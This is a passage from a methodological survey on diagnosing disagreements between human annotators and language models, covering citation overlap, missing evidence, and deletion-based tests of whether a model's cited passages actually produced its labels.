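Some of these disagreements may arise because coders interpret the categories differently, not because one of them missed evidence. For example, a coder could record the phrase "authentic dialect vocabulary" as a comment on word choice, natural voice or both. Comparing quotations would show whether two coders who recorded different types of argument had noticed the same words, but Haverals and Martin report agreement only on the labels, not on the quotations.

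Agreement on whether a mention was favorable was high partly because the researchers could calculate it only when both sides had found the argument, which left out the most doubtful cases. The explanations were also written to defend a choice between two stories, so the favored story was usually obvious. A vague promise in a safety policy would be harder to judge.

The experiment also shows that a model can cite the same words for opposite conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4 compared two science-fiction versions of a story, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4. When the versions had the correct authors' names, it praised invented words such as "astrohelicoptering" in Queneau's version. When the researchers swapped the names, it criticized the same words as excessive. Across 5,846 such pairs, the models changed their choice of story 32.5% of the time. When people and models disagree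 about a passage, it is worth checking whether both had the same information about its author.

### How often does each cause occur?

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count of reasons for disagreement. It used six reviews of software engineering research, for which people and models had judged the relevance of more than 1,000 papers from their titles and abstracts. Agreement between people and models ranged from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.77 across the reviews. Four reviews used at least two human judges, and the other two relied on one for this comparison. The models were mostly small ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini.

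The models gave brief reasons for their decisions, and the researchers used these and the abstracts to sort 108 disagreements.

| Reason for the disagreement | Number |
|---|---|
| The model inferred a topic incorrectly or misapplied a criterion | 36 |
| The topic was not the paper's main focus | 23 |
| People and the model drew the boundary of a term differently | 19 |
| The abstract lacked necessary information | 13 |
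| The model gave too much weight to a keyword | 8 |
| The person had made an error | 5 |
| The instructions combined the criteria incorrectly | 4 |

These figures are sums of the published counts for each review. The article's text gives slightly lower totals for two categories, 32 for incorrect inferences and 18 for boundaries.

The study divides the disagreements into 49 cases of "evidence loss" and 59 "false positives". Evidence loss means that the model rejected a paper that people had accepted, so the review would lose that paper as evidence. Both kinds of disagreement could result from missed text, a different interpretation or a simple slip.

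Many of the disagreements concerned interpretation. One model classified a study at Volvo Trucks as outside the software industry, while the researcher counted any company that develops software. In other cases, the models confused studies about testing AI with studies about using AI to test software, even though the criteria distinguished between them. One model gave the right reason but the wrong decision, probably because a criterion was phrased in the negative. If so, the error was in recording the label, and rephrasing the criterion might prevent it.

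The five human errors come closest to being cases of missed evidence. In each, a person changed a decision after reading the model's reason, which mentioned something they had overlooked. The evidence was inconclusive in one of the five. The researchers had no equivalent category for text that a model overlooked, so this count can't show whether people or models miss more.

Some of the models' oversights may have been counted under other categories. One abstract mentioned time pressure in a single vague sentence, and both models rejected the paper although people accepted it. Mäntylä and colleagues attributed this to a lack of information in the abstract, but the models might have missed the sentence or treated it as too slight to matter. Requiring a quotation, or providing a field for relevant passages that didn't justify inclusion, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

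The totals also depend heavily on a few repeated errors. Of the 36 incorrect inferences, 13 came from a review of AI in education, in which one model repeatedly inferred an educational setting that the abstracts didn't mention. Of the 23 disagreements about a paper's main focus, 15 came from the review of time pressure, mostly because a model accepted papers that mentioned time pressure only as background. Because a model can repeat the same error across a whole collection, one correction may resolve many disagreements.

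The studies reached different results partly because some of them couldn't detect certain causes.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Could it reveal text the model missed? | Could it reveal text people missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillias and colleagues | 56 flagged answers about full papers | Yes | Yes |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* | 13 known contradictions in full papers | Yes | Yes, through the models' additional findings |
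| Dunivin and colleagues | 360 positive labels on emails | No | No |
| Mäntylä and colleagues | 108 disagreements about titles and abstracts | Only indirectly | Yes |

There is no reliable overall figure for how often models and people disagree because of missed evidence. The strongest signs of missed evidence are in the studies of full research papers, where relevant text is easy to overlook. Differences of interpretation are more prominent in the studies of emails and abstracts. Disagreements among human annotators follow a similar pattern, but these studies differ in more than document type.

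Of these studies, only the fisheries and literary ones had both people and models supply supporting passages, and neither article reports how much those passages overlapped. The fisheries team has published both sets of answers and passages, so someone could calculate the overlap for all 363 combinations and check whether it was lower where the researchers found that a person had missed a detail than where a model had misinterpreted the question.

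## What can overlapping or differing citations fail to show?

When a model and an annotator disagree, matching citations usually point to a difference of interpretation, and differing citations to missed evidence. Both rules have exceptions, because a citation shows only the quoted text, and the answer may also have depended on other passages or on knowledge that isn't in the document. Empty citations are even harder to interpret, because there is often no passage to cite for a "no" answer.

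### When the citations match

On factual questions, people who mark the same evidence usually choose the same label. In *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), annotators decided whether Wikipedia supported, refuted or had too little information to judge each of 87,026 claims, and marked the sentences or table cells behind each decision. Agreement on the decision was very high when annotators had marked identical evidence. So when labels differ despite matching citations, it is worth checking for less obvious causes before rewriting the codebook.

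Suppose the model and the human both cite only sentence 4 of the constructed policy, "We will seek outside testing of our models before release," but the model answers "yes" and the human answers "no". They seem to disagree about "will seek", but their answers could differ for several other reasons.

The human may have relied on a passage without quoting it. Perhaps the human accepts "will seek" as a commitment but answers "no" because sentence 11 exempts minor updates. The human might still cite sentence 4 because it addresses the question most directly. If the model overlooked sentence 11, the labels differ because the model missed evidence, and a new rule about "will seek" would change neither label.

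Annotators sometimes leave out evidence that their labels depend on. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) reviewed 227 decisions by annotators of *FEVER*, an earlier dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia. Only 4 had the wrong label. In most of the faulty cases, the label was right but the marked sentences weren't enough to justify it.

One remedy is to have annotators check their own citations. The FEVER guidelines told annotators to imagine having only the selected sentences and to ask whether these gave a strong reason for the label. Aly and colleagues added a final screen that showed the marked evidence beside the chosen label. Either step might prompt the human to add sentence 11, though each document would then need one more check.

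Two people who quote the same sentence can also disagree because of outside knowledge. Suppose the human answers "no" because of a news report that the company owns its "outside" tester. Nothing in the policy reveals this, so the model couldn't find the reason by rereading it. In a real example from Jiang and colleagues, a text said that some wax models were on display in a museum, and annotators had to judge whether thousands of people came to see them. One chose "either true or false" because the text didn't mention visitors, while another chose "true" because museums generally attract many people.

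Some annotators rely on background knowledge, such as social norms and likely causes, far more than others. Hong and colleagues compared four people who had labeled the same 115 short texts. One used such knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others used it in 20% and 16%.

Asking for a reason with each quotation would reveal much of this. In *LiTEx*, a researcher sorted the written explanations for 1,002 pairs of texts into eight types of reasoning. All the explanations for a pair supported the same label, but 61% of the pairs had explanations of more than one type. For example, two annotators highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to show that a man in an Alaska sweatshirt wasn't wearing a tank top. One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska.

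Reasons are fairly expensive to collect. Jiang and colleagues paid $0.60 per item for a label, highlights and a written explanation. At their rate of $12 to $18 an hour, that is two to three minutes of work on a pair of very short texts. It would be cheaper to ask for a reason only when an annotator used information from outside the document, although annotators may not always notice when they do.

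The model and the human may also agree about what sentence 4 means but set different thresholds for scoring it. Suppose the codebook replaces "yes" and "no" with a five-point scale for the strength of a commitment. Both regard "will seek" as a serious promise that stops short of a guarantee, but the model scores it 4 and the human scores it 3. Showing them more of the policy would change neither score, so this counts as a difference of interpretation under the counterfactual definition. But a rule about "will seek" would not fix the same disagreement over "intend to" and "aim to".

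A consistent difference in labels across many documents suggests that annotators draw the boundaries between labels in different places. Hong and colleagues found that four annotators labeling the same texts chose "neutral", meaning that a statement could be true or false, at rates from 44% to nearly 60%. Some of them probably required more certainty than others before choosing "true" or "false", though their use of outside knowledge may also have contributed. Sample sentences for each point on the scale would help, but the team would have to agree on them and then relabel the documents near each boundary.

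Finally, the human may have clicked "no" when they meant "yes", or misread the text. Both errors may be hard to spot from a citation. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), the published version of the study of short texts, annotators' explanations showed that they had misread the sentences in 6 of 1,415 responses. All six labels differed from the other annotators' labels for the same items.

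### Labels that are both correct

Two different labels can also both be right. *ToxiREX* examined this by having annotators review their own disagreements. GPT-4o had labeled most of the Reddit comments in the dataset, but three people had labeled each comment in the test set. If they thought a comment had a toxic implication, they wrote down the implication, answered questions about it and marked the relevant words. The questions included who the comment was about, what it implied about them, and whether this concerned the past, present or future.

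The review covered 47 English comments on which the annotators had agreed about the basic questions, such as whether the comment had a toxic implication. The annotators first checked their own answers for errors while looking at the other annotators' answers. They then sorted the remaining differences by cause and discussed the difficult cases. The table shows the results as percentages of the 47 comments. The last column compares complete statements, which a program assembled from each annotator's answers.

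| | Who it is about | What it implies | Past, present or future | Complete statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 68% | 38% | 34% | 4% |
| Different because of an error | 6% | 11% | 4% | 6% |
| Different but equally correct | 11% | 23% | 38% | 32% |
| Different perspectives | 13% | 15% | 19% | 36% |
| None of these causes | 2% | 13% | 4% | 22% |

Some comments had more than one cause, and the table counts each of these in the lowest row that applies.

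One comment described police violence at a protest in Belgium. Two annotators recorded that the police "had" behaved badly, and a third that they "have". All three annotators could have relied on the same words, and they accepted both answers. Similarly, annotators of the safety policy might be asked whether a commitment covers current or future models. Sentence 4 could cover both, so two annotators might choose different labels without disagreeing.

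The last column shows how combining many questions into one result can overstate disagreement. Only 4% of the complete statements were identical, but after the review, 43% were identical, compatible or different only because of an error. The other 57% still involved a real difference, so most of the disagreement can't be dismissed as harmless.

Letting annotators select every label that applies would remove some of these false disagreements but make the labels harder to compare and count. Reviewing the disagreements afterwards gives more information but takes much more work, so the researchers limited it to 47 of the 499 English comments in the test set.

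*ToxiREX* also shows that GPT-4o and human annotators can mark similar words and still disagree about what a comment implies. The researchers scored GPT-4o's answers against human answers on a scale from 0 to 1, then repeated the comparison using only the cases in which the words marked by the model and the human had a Jaccard index of at least 0.5. GPT-4o's score for identifying who a comment was about rose from 0.76 to 0.87, though the selected cases may have been easier. Its score for identifying what the comment implied barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.50.

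### When the citations differ

A document may state the same fact twice. Suppose sentence 12 of the policy is a summary that reads, "In short, we will seek outside tests before release." The model cites sentence 4 and answers "yes", while the human cites sentence 12 and answers "no". Their citations don't overlap, but both sentences give the same information. The model and the human disagree about how to read "will seek", just as they would if both had cited sentence 4.

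A citation that differs from the annotators' can be just as good. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition based on FEVER in which 23 teams built systems that labeled claims and returned supporting sentences from Wikipedia. Volunteers and organizers then checked the systems' evidence for 618 claims. Among the claims that the original annotators had marked as supported or refuted, they found 308 new sets of valid evidence but only 3 wrong labels. The organizers had favored claims that many systems got wrong, so these figures don't measure how common alternative evidence is in general.

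Researchers can group passages that say the same thing and compare the groups, so that duplicate facts don't lower the overlap score. Someone has to read the passages to group them, which is quick for 12 sentences but slow for a long report. Another option is for annotators to record several sets of evidence for each claim. Aly and colleagues allowed up to three sets, each sufficient for the label on its own, so a model's citation could match any of them. But finding the second and third sets takes extra time, and a document may contain more than three.

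Annotators may also stop citing sentences once they have enough evidence. Suppose the human answers "no" because "will seek" isn't a commitment, and cites only sentence 4. The model cites sentences 4 and 11 but answers "yes", because it accepts "will seek" as a commitment and doesn't count a minor update as a release. The human's citations are contained in the model's, so the decision table suggests that the human missed sentence 11. But the human read the exemption in sentence 11 and didn't cite it because sentence 4 had already settled the answer.

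Thorne and colleagues measured how much evidence FEVER's ordinary annotators left out. These annotators had been advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. For 1% of the claims, expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched Wikipedia for every sentence that could be evidence. About 95% of the sentences the ordinary annotators had marked were also in the experts' sets, but they had found only 72% of the experts' sentences.

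Many of these omissions were harmless. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about films he had appeared in. An annotator who marked only one of the 34 would have very low recall but wouldn't have missed anything important. Asking every annotator for all the evidence would waste much of their time on claims like this, so it makes more sense to ask for all of it on a sample of documents, to learn how much annotators normally leave out.

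Early stopping is likely to affect "no" labels more than "yes" labels. In FEVEROUS, annotators had to find evidence for every part of a claim to support it, but they could refute it by finding evidence against any one part. Similarly, in the question about outside testing, a "yes" requires a firm commitment that covers every release, while either weak wording or an exemption is enough for a "no". Two careful people who answer "no" may therefore cite different sentences. Researchers should measure how much human citations normally overlap separately for each label.

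The annotation form can make citations differ. DeYoung and colleagues describe a dataset of paired texts in which annotators who labeled a pair contradictory had to highlight words in both texts, while those who labeled it neutral could highlight words only in the second. Two people who chose different labels would therefore highlight different words even if they had considered the same ones.

Such restrictions can also mislead researchers who reuse the data. *LiTEx*, which draws on the same dataset, reports that annotators highlighted very little of the first text when their reason was that it didn't mention something. The form probably produced much of this pattern, since most of these explanations were for neutral pairs, although annotators also can't highlight missing information. Using one form for all labels takes no extra work if researchers decide on it before they start, but once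 they have collected the data, they can only fix the problem by collecting the citations again.

### When people count different words as evidence

Annotators who agree on a label often mark different words, and *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* tested whether these choices vary with age and ethnicity. Its 744 annotators were Black, Latino or white, and either younger than 36 or older than 37, which made six groups. Each person labeled about ten short texts and marked the words that supported each label. Some judged whether a sentence from a review was positive or negative, and others answered common-sense questions. Each text had one annotator from each group.

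The researchers compared the marked words only when all six people had chosen the same label. This left 209 of 480 sentences in one set of reviews, 152 of 263 in another, and 161 of 500 common-sense questions. The marked words still differed between groups. The words White annotators marked were on average closer to those the other groups marked, while the words younger Black annotators marked in the reviews overlapped least with the others'. Overlap was lowest on the common-sense questions. For a question about where people would stand in a line outside, the researchers note that annotators who all chose "bus depot" could reasonably have marked "people standing", "a line outside" or both.

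Annotators could easily read these texts in full, so missed evidence probably doesn't explain the differences. It is less certain how much of the variation comes from age and ethnicity, because the study had only one person per group for each text and couldn't measure how much two people from the same group would have differed.

The baseline for comparing a model with human annotators is how much two people's citations normally overlap. If those two people have similar backgrounds, their citations may overlap more than most people's would. A model, or an annotator with a different background, could then seem to miss evidence when they had only marked different words. A more varied group of annotators would give a better baseline but takes more effort to recruit. The researchers excluded 185 of their original 929 participants from the analysis, many because the ethnicity they reported didn't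 match their recruitment profile, and had to find replacements.

Running several models would be a cheaper way to estimate normal human variation. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reproduce this variation. They gave models the exact instructions that human annotators had received for judging pairs of short texts, and treated each response as if it came from a separate participant. They varied the responses by changing the generation settings, using models of different sizes from the same family, and combining responses from unrelated models.

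Groups of models could produce a mix of labels similar to people's, but they had their own patterns of disagreement, and their explanations were longer and much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models shouldn't simply replace human annotators when the diversity of human judgment matters. A group of models would also be a doubtful baseline for citations, because the models could match people's mix of labels while disagreeing in different ways.

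Annotators may also mark different words because a text makes several points. In the *ToxiREX* review, one comment discussed an earthquake in Turkey and accused President Erdoğan of abandoning secularism. One annotator recorded the harm to Muslim Turks as the main implication, while the other two recorded criticism of Erdoğan or his government. All three accepted these answers as correct. The same could happen if a codebook asked for the "main weakness" of the company's testing policy. One person might cite "will seek" and another the exemption, even if both had noticed both problems. Separate questions about wording and exemptions would avoid this, but annotators would have to answer two questions for every policy.

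### Passages that someone read and rejected

Passages that someone read but judged irrelevant are the hardest to classify. In Case B, only the human cited the exemption in sentence 11, but the model may have processed that sentence too and rejected it as irrelevant because a minor update isn't a release.

Missed evidence can be hard to distinguish from a difference of interpretation, because annotators must decide what "release" means before they can decide whether sentence 11 is relevant. An annotator who doesn't count minor updates as releases may pass over the sentence so quickly that they can't later say whether they considered it.

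It helps to ask separately whether the annotator had noticed the passage and whether pointing it out would change the label.

| | Pointing it out changes the label | Pointing it out doesn't change the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Had not noticed the passage** | Missed evidence | An oversight that didn't cause the disagreement |
| **Had read and rejected it** | A hasty judgment about relevance | Difference of interpretation |

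A hasty judgment fits neither category well. Suppose an annotator reads sentence 11, takes it for an administrative detail, and answers "yes". When a colleague points to the sentence, the annotator thinks again and answers "no". Because the label changes, this would count as missed evidence under the counterfactual definition, even though the annotator had already read the sentence. Splitting the policy into shorter parts might not help, but an instruction to consider how each exemption affects the answer probably would.

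Citations can't show which of the two rows of the table applies, since an annotator would leave out the passage in either case. Even a cited passage may have had little to do with the decision. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the written explanations mentioned on average only 57% of the words that annotators had highlighted, though some of the unmentioned words may still have mattered.

A field for passages that count against the label could also cover passages that the annotator judged irrelevant. However, a long policy may have dozens of sentences about testing, and listing them all would take longer than labeling the policy. The form could ask for at most three passages that another reader might cite for a different label. Asking for rejected passages may also prompt annotators to look at text they would otherwise have skipped.

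A record of what human annotators opened provides some evidence without asking them extra questions. Aly and colleagues logged the search terms their annotators entered and the links they clicked, which requires specialized software. Such a log can show that an annotator never opened the page with the decisive passage, but not whether an annotator who opened it read a particular sentence. Similarly, the text sent to a model shows what the model received but not what affected its answer.

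### When there is nothing to cite

An annotator who reads all 12 sentences of a policy and finds no mention of outside testing may answer "no" and leave the citation field empty. Another who stops reading after the third sentence may do the same. The two annotations look identical, although only the first is good evidence that the policy contains no commitment to outside testing.

FEVER has this problem on a large scale. Its annotators marked evidence only when they considered a claim supported or refuted. The other 48,973 claims, about 26% of the total, are labeled "not enough information" and have no evidence. When the competition's volunteers and organizers checked the systems' evidence for 618 claims, they found 87 with this label that should have been labeled differently, because Wikipedia supported 44 and refuted 43. The original annotators had probably missed the evidence.

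The same check found only three errors among the claims that did have citations, but the difference is partly due to how the labels are defined. A claim labeled "not enough information" is mislabeled if annotators missed any sentence that settles it, while a claim already labeled "supported" keeps its label if they missed another supporting sentence. An overlooked passage is therefore more likely to make the label wrong when a claim has no citations, so researchers who can recheck only some of their documents should start with the documents for those claims.

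An empty citation field also doesn't show whether a policy contains text that is relevant but insufficient. One policy might never mention outside testing, while another says that the company "values the work of outside testers". The correct answer for both is "no", but the second is easier to get wrong because a model could mistake this remark for a promise to use outside testers.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, showed that a model can learn to recognize missing evidence without learning to recognize insufficient evidence. They trained small language models to decide whether a text supported a scientific claim, refuted it or didn't provide enough information. Only the "not enough information" examples varied between versions of the training data. In one version, these examples contained a placeholder instead of evidence. In others, they contained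 unrelated text, or related text that didn't settle the claim.

A model trained with placeholders got a perfect score when the test also used placeholders, but it recognized none of the 54 cases in which people had confirmed that the text was related yet insufficient. A model trained with unrelated text recognized 22% of these cases and wrongly labeled 57% "supported". Models trained with related but insufficient text recognized 68% or 69%, depending on how the researchers had selected the text.

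These were small models trained for one task, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current general-purpose model would make the same mistake. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a more general model, handled the difficult cases well, but it failed in the same way after the researchers trained it only with placeholders. Anyone comparing labels should therefore test a model on both kinds of "no", because it could do very well on policies that never mention outside testing and still fail on those that discuss it without promising anything.

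Unmarked text can still be evidence. For part of their data, Qiu and colleagues used related passages that weren't marked as evidence for the claim. Two annotators checked 250 of these examples and rejected 10.8%. Some of the rejected passages supported or refuted the claim, and others were ambiguous or unusable.

Aly and colleagues addressed empty citations by requiring evidence for every label. When annotators chose "not enough information", they had to mark the text most relevant to the claim, even though it didn't settle the matter. For the second policy, this rule would require an annotator to quote the remark about valuing outside testers. Researchers could then see that the annotator had found the passage and judged it too weak.

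This requirement added little work to FEVEROUS, because only about 5% of its claims had that label. In a collection of safety policies, "no" might be the most common answer, and annotators would spend much of their time choosing passages that don't prove anything. Two people may also reasonably disagree about which insufficient passage is the most relevant, so low overlap between these citations would mean little. If a policy never addresses the subject, any choice of passage would be arbitrary, so the form would still need a separate box for policies with no relevant passage.

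A codebook should also explain what annotators may infer when the evidence leaves something out. FEVER and FEVEROUS give different instructions for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer. The FEVER guidelines call for "not enough information", because she could have two nationalities. The FEVEROUS guidelines call for "refuted" if the evidence would make a reader feel misled by the claim, as it would here. Two annotators could therefore cite the same sentence and follow their own guidelines correctly, but choose different labels.

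Without a clear rule, annotators decide for themselves whether a statement is false or could be either true or false when the text doesn't settle it. Hong and colleagues describe a text about an author's "hunches" and a statement that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators gave the same reason, that the text didn't say whether the hunches were realistic, but one concluded that the statement could be true or false and the other that it was false.

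Suppose a safety policy lists every check that a model must pass before release, and outside testing isn't on the list. If the codebook's labels are "yes", "no" and "not stated", one annotator may choose "no" because the list seems complete, while another may choose "not stated" because the policy never rules out outside testing. A rule like the one in FEVEROUS would favor "no". Aly and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of rule allows more ambiguity, because the answer depends partly on what each annotator expects a document to mention.

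## Do the quoted passages show what produced the label?

A citation can pass every check described so far without showing how the model or annotator arrived at the label. Suppose a model answers "yes" for the constructed policy and quotes sentence 4, "We will seek outside testing of our models before release." String matching would find the sentence in the policy, and the support check would pass because a reader could reasonably infer "yes" from it. But the model may have relied on another sentence, or on news coverage in its training data, and picked sentence 4 afterwards because it looked suitable. Neither check can detect this. That is a problem for the sorting method, which treats the passages each side cited as the ones that side took into account.

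In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of Germany. A model can produce "Berlin" from memory, then find and cite a document that supports it, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document. They define a faithful citation as one that both supports the statement and causally affected it. For diagnosing disagreements, it is more useful to assess support separately and call a citation faithful whenever the cited text influenced the label, because text can influence a label without supporting it.

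### Citations added after answering from memory

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer questions from supplied documents. They collected its answers and citations for questions people had typed into a search engine. They then took short phrases the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A bare phrase gives no information, so a model that cites it is probably matching words.

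When the researchers planted the phrase in a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document in 12% of the answers that repeated the phrase. The share rose to 57% for documents the model had considered relevant but not cited, and to 55% for documents it had cited for something else. Because the phrases were planted, these figures don't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant document may also have contained other information that made citing it reasonable.

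In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) later measured how often models answer from memory when the documents contain the answer. They looked for a value, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and its documents, replaced it with a false one throughout the documents, and asked again. A model that repeated the original value must have answered from memory, while one that gave the false value had used the documents.

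Among answers that gave one value or the other, the share from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Four of the six models cited a source for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for their other answers, so a reader couldn't have told the two kinds apart by whether they had a citation.

The researchers also tried an automated check of whether the cited source supports the answer, but it did no better than chance at identifying answers given from memory. They argue that no such check could work, because a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but the edited documents in this experiment contradicted the remembered value, and a good checker should have detected the contradiction. The result partly reflects the weakness of the small checking models.

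The percentages depend on the size of the edit. For one model, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the false year was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Models evidently answer from memory more often when a document looks wrong. An early version of the experiment left titles unchanged, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. Correcting the titles roughly halved the percentages.

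All six models were small, and a year is simpler to memorize than a judgment about a safety policy. Still, a model could easily have learned opinions about a well-known AI company. Replacing the company's name with a neutral one before labeling would make it harder for the model to use those opinions.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see how it decides whether to cite. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision. Much depended on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors.

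The researchers restored more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the components involved in citing, with almost no effect on the answers. This suggests that the process that produces a citation can be separate from the one that produces the answer. The evidence comes from one fairly small model answering one-fact questions, so other models may not work this way.

### Deletion tests

The usual way to test whether a passage influenced a label is to remove it and see what happens. DeYoung and colleagues, whose collection of datasets supplied several of the overlap figures given earlier, define two measures of this kind. Both use the probability that the model assigns to the label it originally chose:

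Comprehensiveness = p(label | whole document) − p(label | document without the citation)

Sufficiency = p(label | whole document) − p(label | citation alone)

Suppose the model cites sentence 4 and assigns these probabilities to "yes":

| Text the model receives | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| The whole policy | 0.90 |
| The policy without sentence 4 | 0.30 |
| Sentence 4 alone | 0.85 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so removing the sentence greatly reduced the model's confidence. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the sentence was almost enough by itself. A faithful citation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although some later studies reverse the second scale so that higher is better. A negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the text it cited.

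Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. A researcher can instead run the model on each version of the document many times and count how often it answers "yes".

Removing almost any text can lower a model's confidence, so the scores need a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways to find the words that most influenced a movie-review classifier. Removing random words gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.058. Words chosen by LIME, which tests how small changes to a text affect the classifier, scored 0.187. Words chosen by the classifier's internal attention weights scored 0.129 but matched human highlights better than LIME's did (0.417 compared with 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 1). Words that match human highlights more closely can therefore have less influence on the model.

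Deleting the passages a model quotes to explain its label can make that label less probable. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a system that labels prompts as safe or unsafe and quotes the parts that explain its decision. Deleting the quoted parts lowered the probability of an "unsafe" label in every combination of training and test data, and deleting more of them lowered it further.

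Deletion can also show whether a passage that the model didn't cite affected its answer. In Case B, the model answers "yes" without citing the exemption in sentence 11. If removing that sentence raises the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.90, the exemption was lowering that probability, so the model hadn't overlooked it. If the probability stays the same, the model may have overlooked the sentence or treated it as irrelevant.

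### Why a deletion test can give the wrong answer

A faithful citation can look unfaithful when the text repeats the cited fact. Suppose again that the policy ends with a summary repeating the promise in sentence 4. The model relies on both but cites only sentence 4. When a researcher deletes that sentence, the probability of "yes" falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, because the summary still supports that answer. Deleting only the summary has just as little effect, so neither sentence seems to matter when tested alone. Deleting both, however, lowers the probability to 0.30.

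Abbas and colleagues found that removing one passage at a time was a poor way to tell whether a model had answered from memory or from the documents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that a model can often give the same answer from the remaining passages or from memory, so removing a passage barely lowers its confidence, whichever source it originally used.

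When a text repeats a fact, one remedy is to delete every passage that states it together. Another is to replace the fact everywhere, as Abbas and colleagues did with years. In the policy, that would mean changing both promises to "We will not seek outside testing" and checking whether the label changes. Replacement makes the model rely on either the text or its memory, while deletion only removes some support.

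The other common objection is that a document with text removed is unlike anything the model normally reads. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a special mask symbol. The classifier never saw that symbol during training for this task, so its answer depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting values, which means the word's measured importance does too.

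Hase and colleagues trained the classifier on texts with words missing as well as on whole texts. It became much less sensitive to missing words, and its accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Most people who label documents with a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can remove whole sentences, which leaves more natural text than removing scattered words.

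Even a clean deletion can change the meaning of what remains. Without sentence 4, the policy still contains "Minor updates are exempt from outside testing." A reader could infer that other releases undergo outside testing, so the model might still answer "yes", but for a new reason. Sentence 4 could then score close to zero even if it was decisive in the original document.

### How faithful are models' explanations of their own labels?

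Brandl and Eberle compared the words that four small open models cited with the words that people had marked. On short English movie reviews, agreement (kappa) was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labor, it was 0.27 to 0.41 for physical or sexual violence, which has more distinctive vocabulary, and only 0.12 to 0.17 for signs that an employer had abused someone's vulnerability.

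They then masked the cited words in the movie reviews and news articles and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the words that a model had cited generally lowered that preference at least as much as masking the words that people had marked, especially when the researchers masked only the first 5% to 10% of the text. A low overlap with human citations therefore doesn't show that a model's citation is unfaithful, because the model may have relied on different words.

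This is encouraging, but the test was lenient. The researchers ranked the cited words by how much damage their removal did, then masked the most damaging first. The fall was less steep when they masked the words the models cited in random order, so the citations evidently mixed influential words with others that mattered less. The citations also came only from correctly labeled texts, so the result may not apply to disputed labels.

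*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) used a different test. It asked ten models to label a text, make the smallest edit that would change their label, and then label the edited text. If the label changed, the model had correctly identified something its decision depended on. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, and larger models also edited more of the words that people had marked as evidence.

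However, when the researchers told a model to identify the key evidence before changing it, the edits overlapped more with the human evidence but changed the label less often. Choosing the prompt that gives the highest overlap with human citations could therefore make the model's citations less faithful.

Another test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that an observer predicts a model's behavior on similar inputs better with the model's explanation than without it. For the safety policies, one could test whether knowing that the model cited "will seek" helps an observer predict its label for a policy that says "aim to". If it did not help, the citation would be of little use for revising the codebook.

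### Influential text that supports nothing

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports the opposite problem, in which the extracted text influenced the label but made little sense as a reason for it. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two programs, MaRC and ISR, to extract the text that most affected each prediction. A legal expert read the extracts from ten cases and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach one.

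| | Random words | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Sufficiency (reversed, so higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Cases in which the extracts failed both of the expert's tests | Not assessed | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Many extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based", and some stopped just before an important legal term. A second expert, who picked out evidence by hand, mostly chose whole paragraphs.

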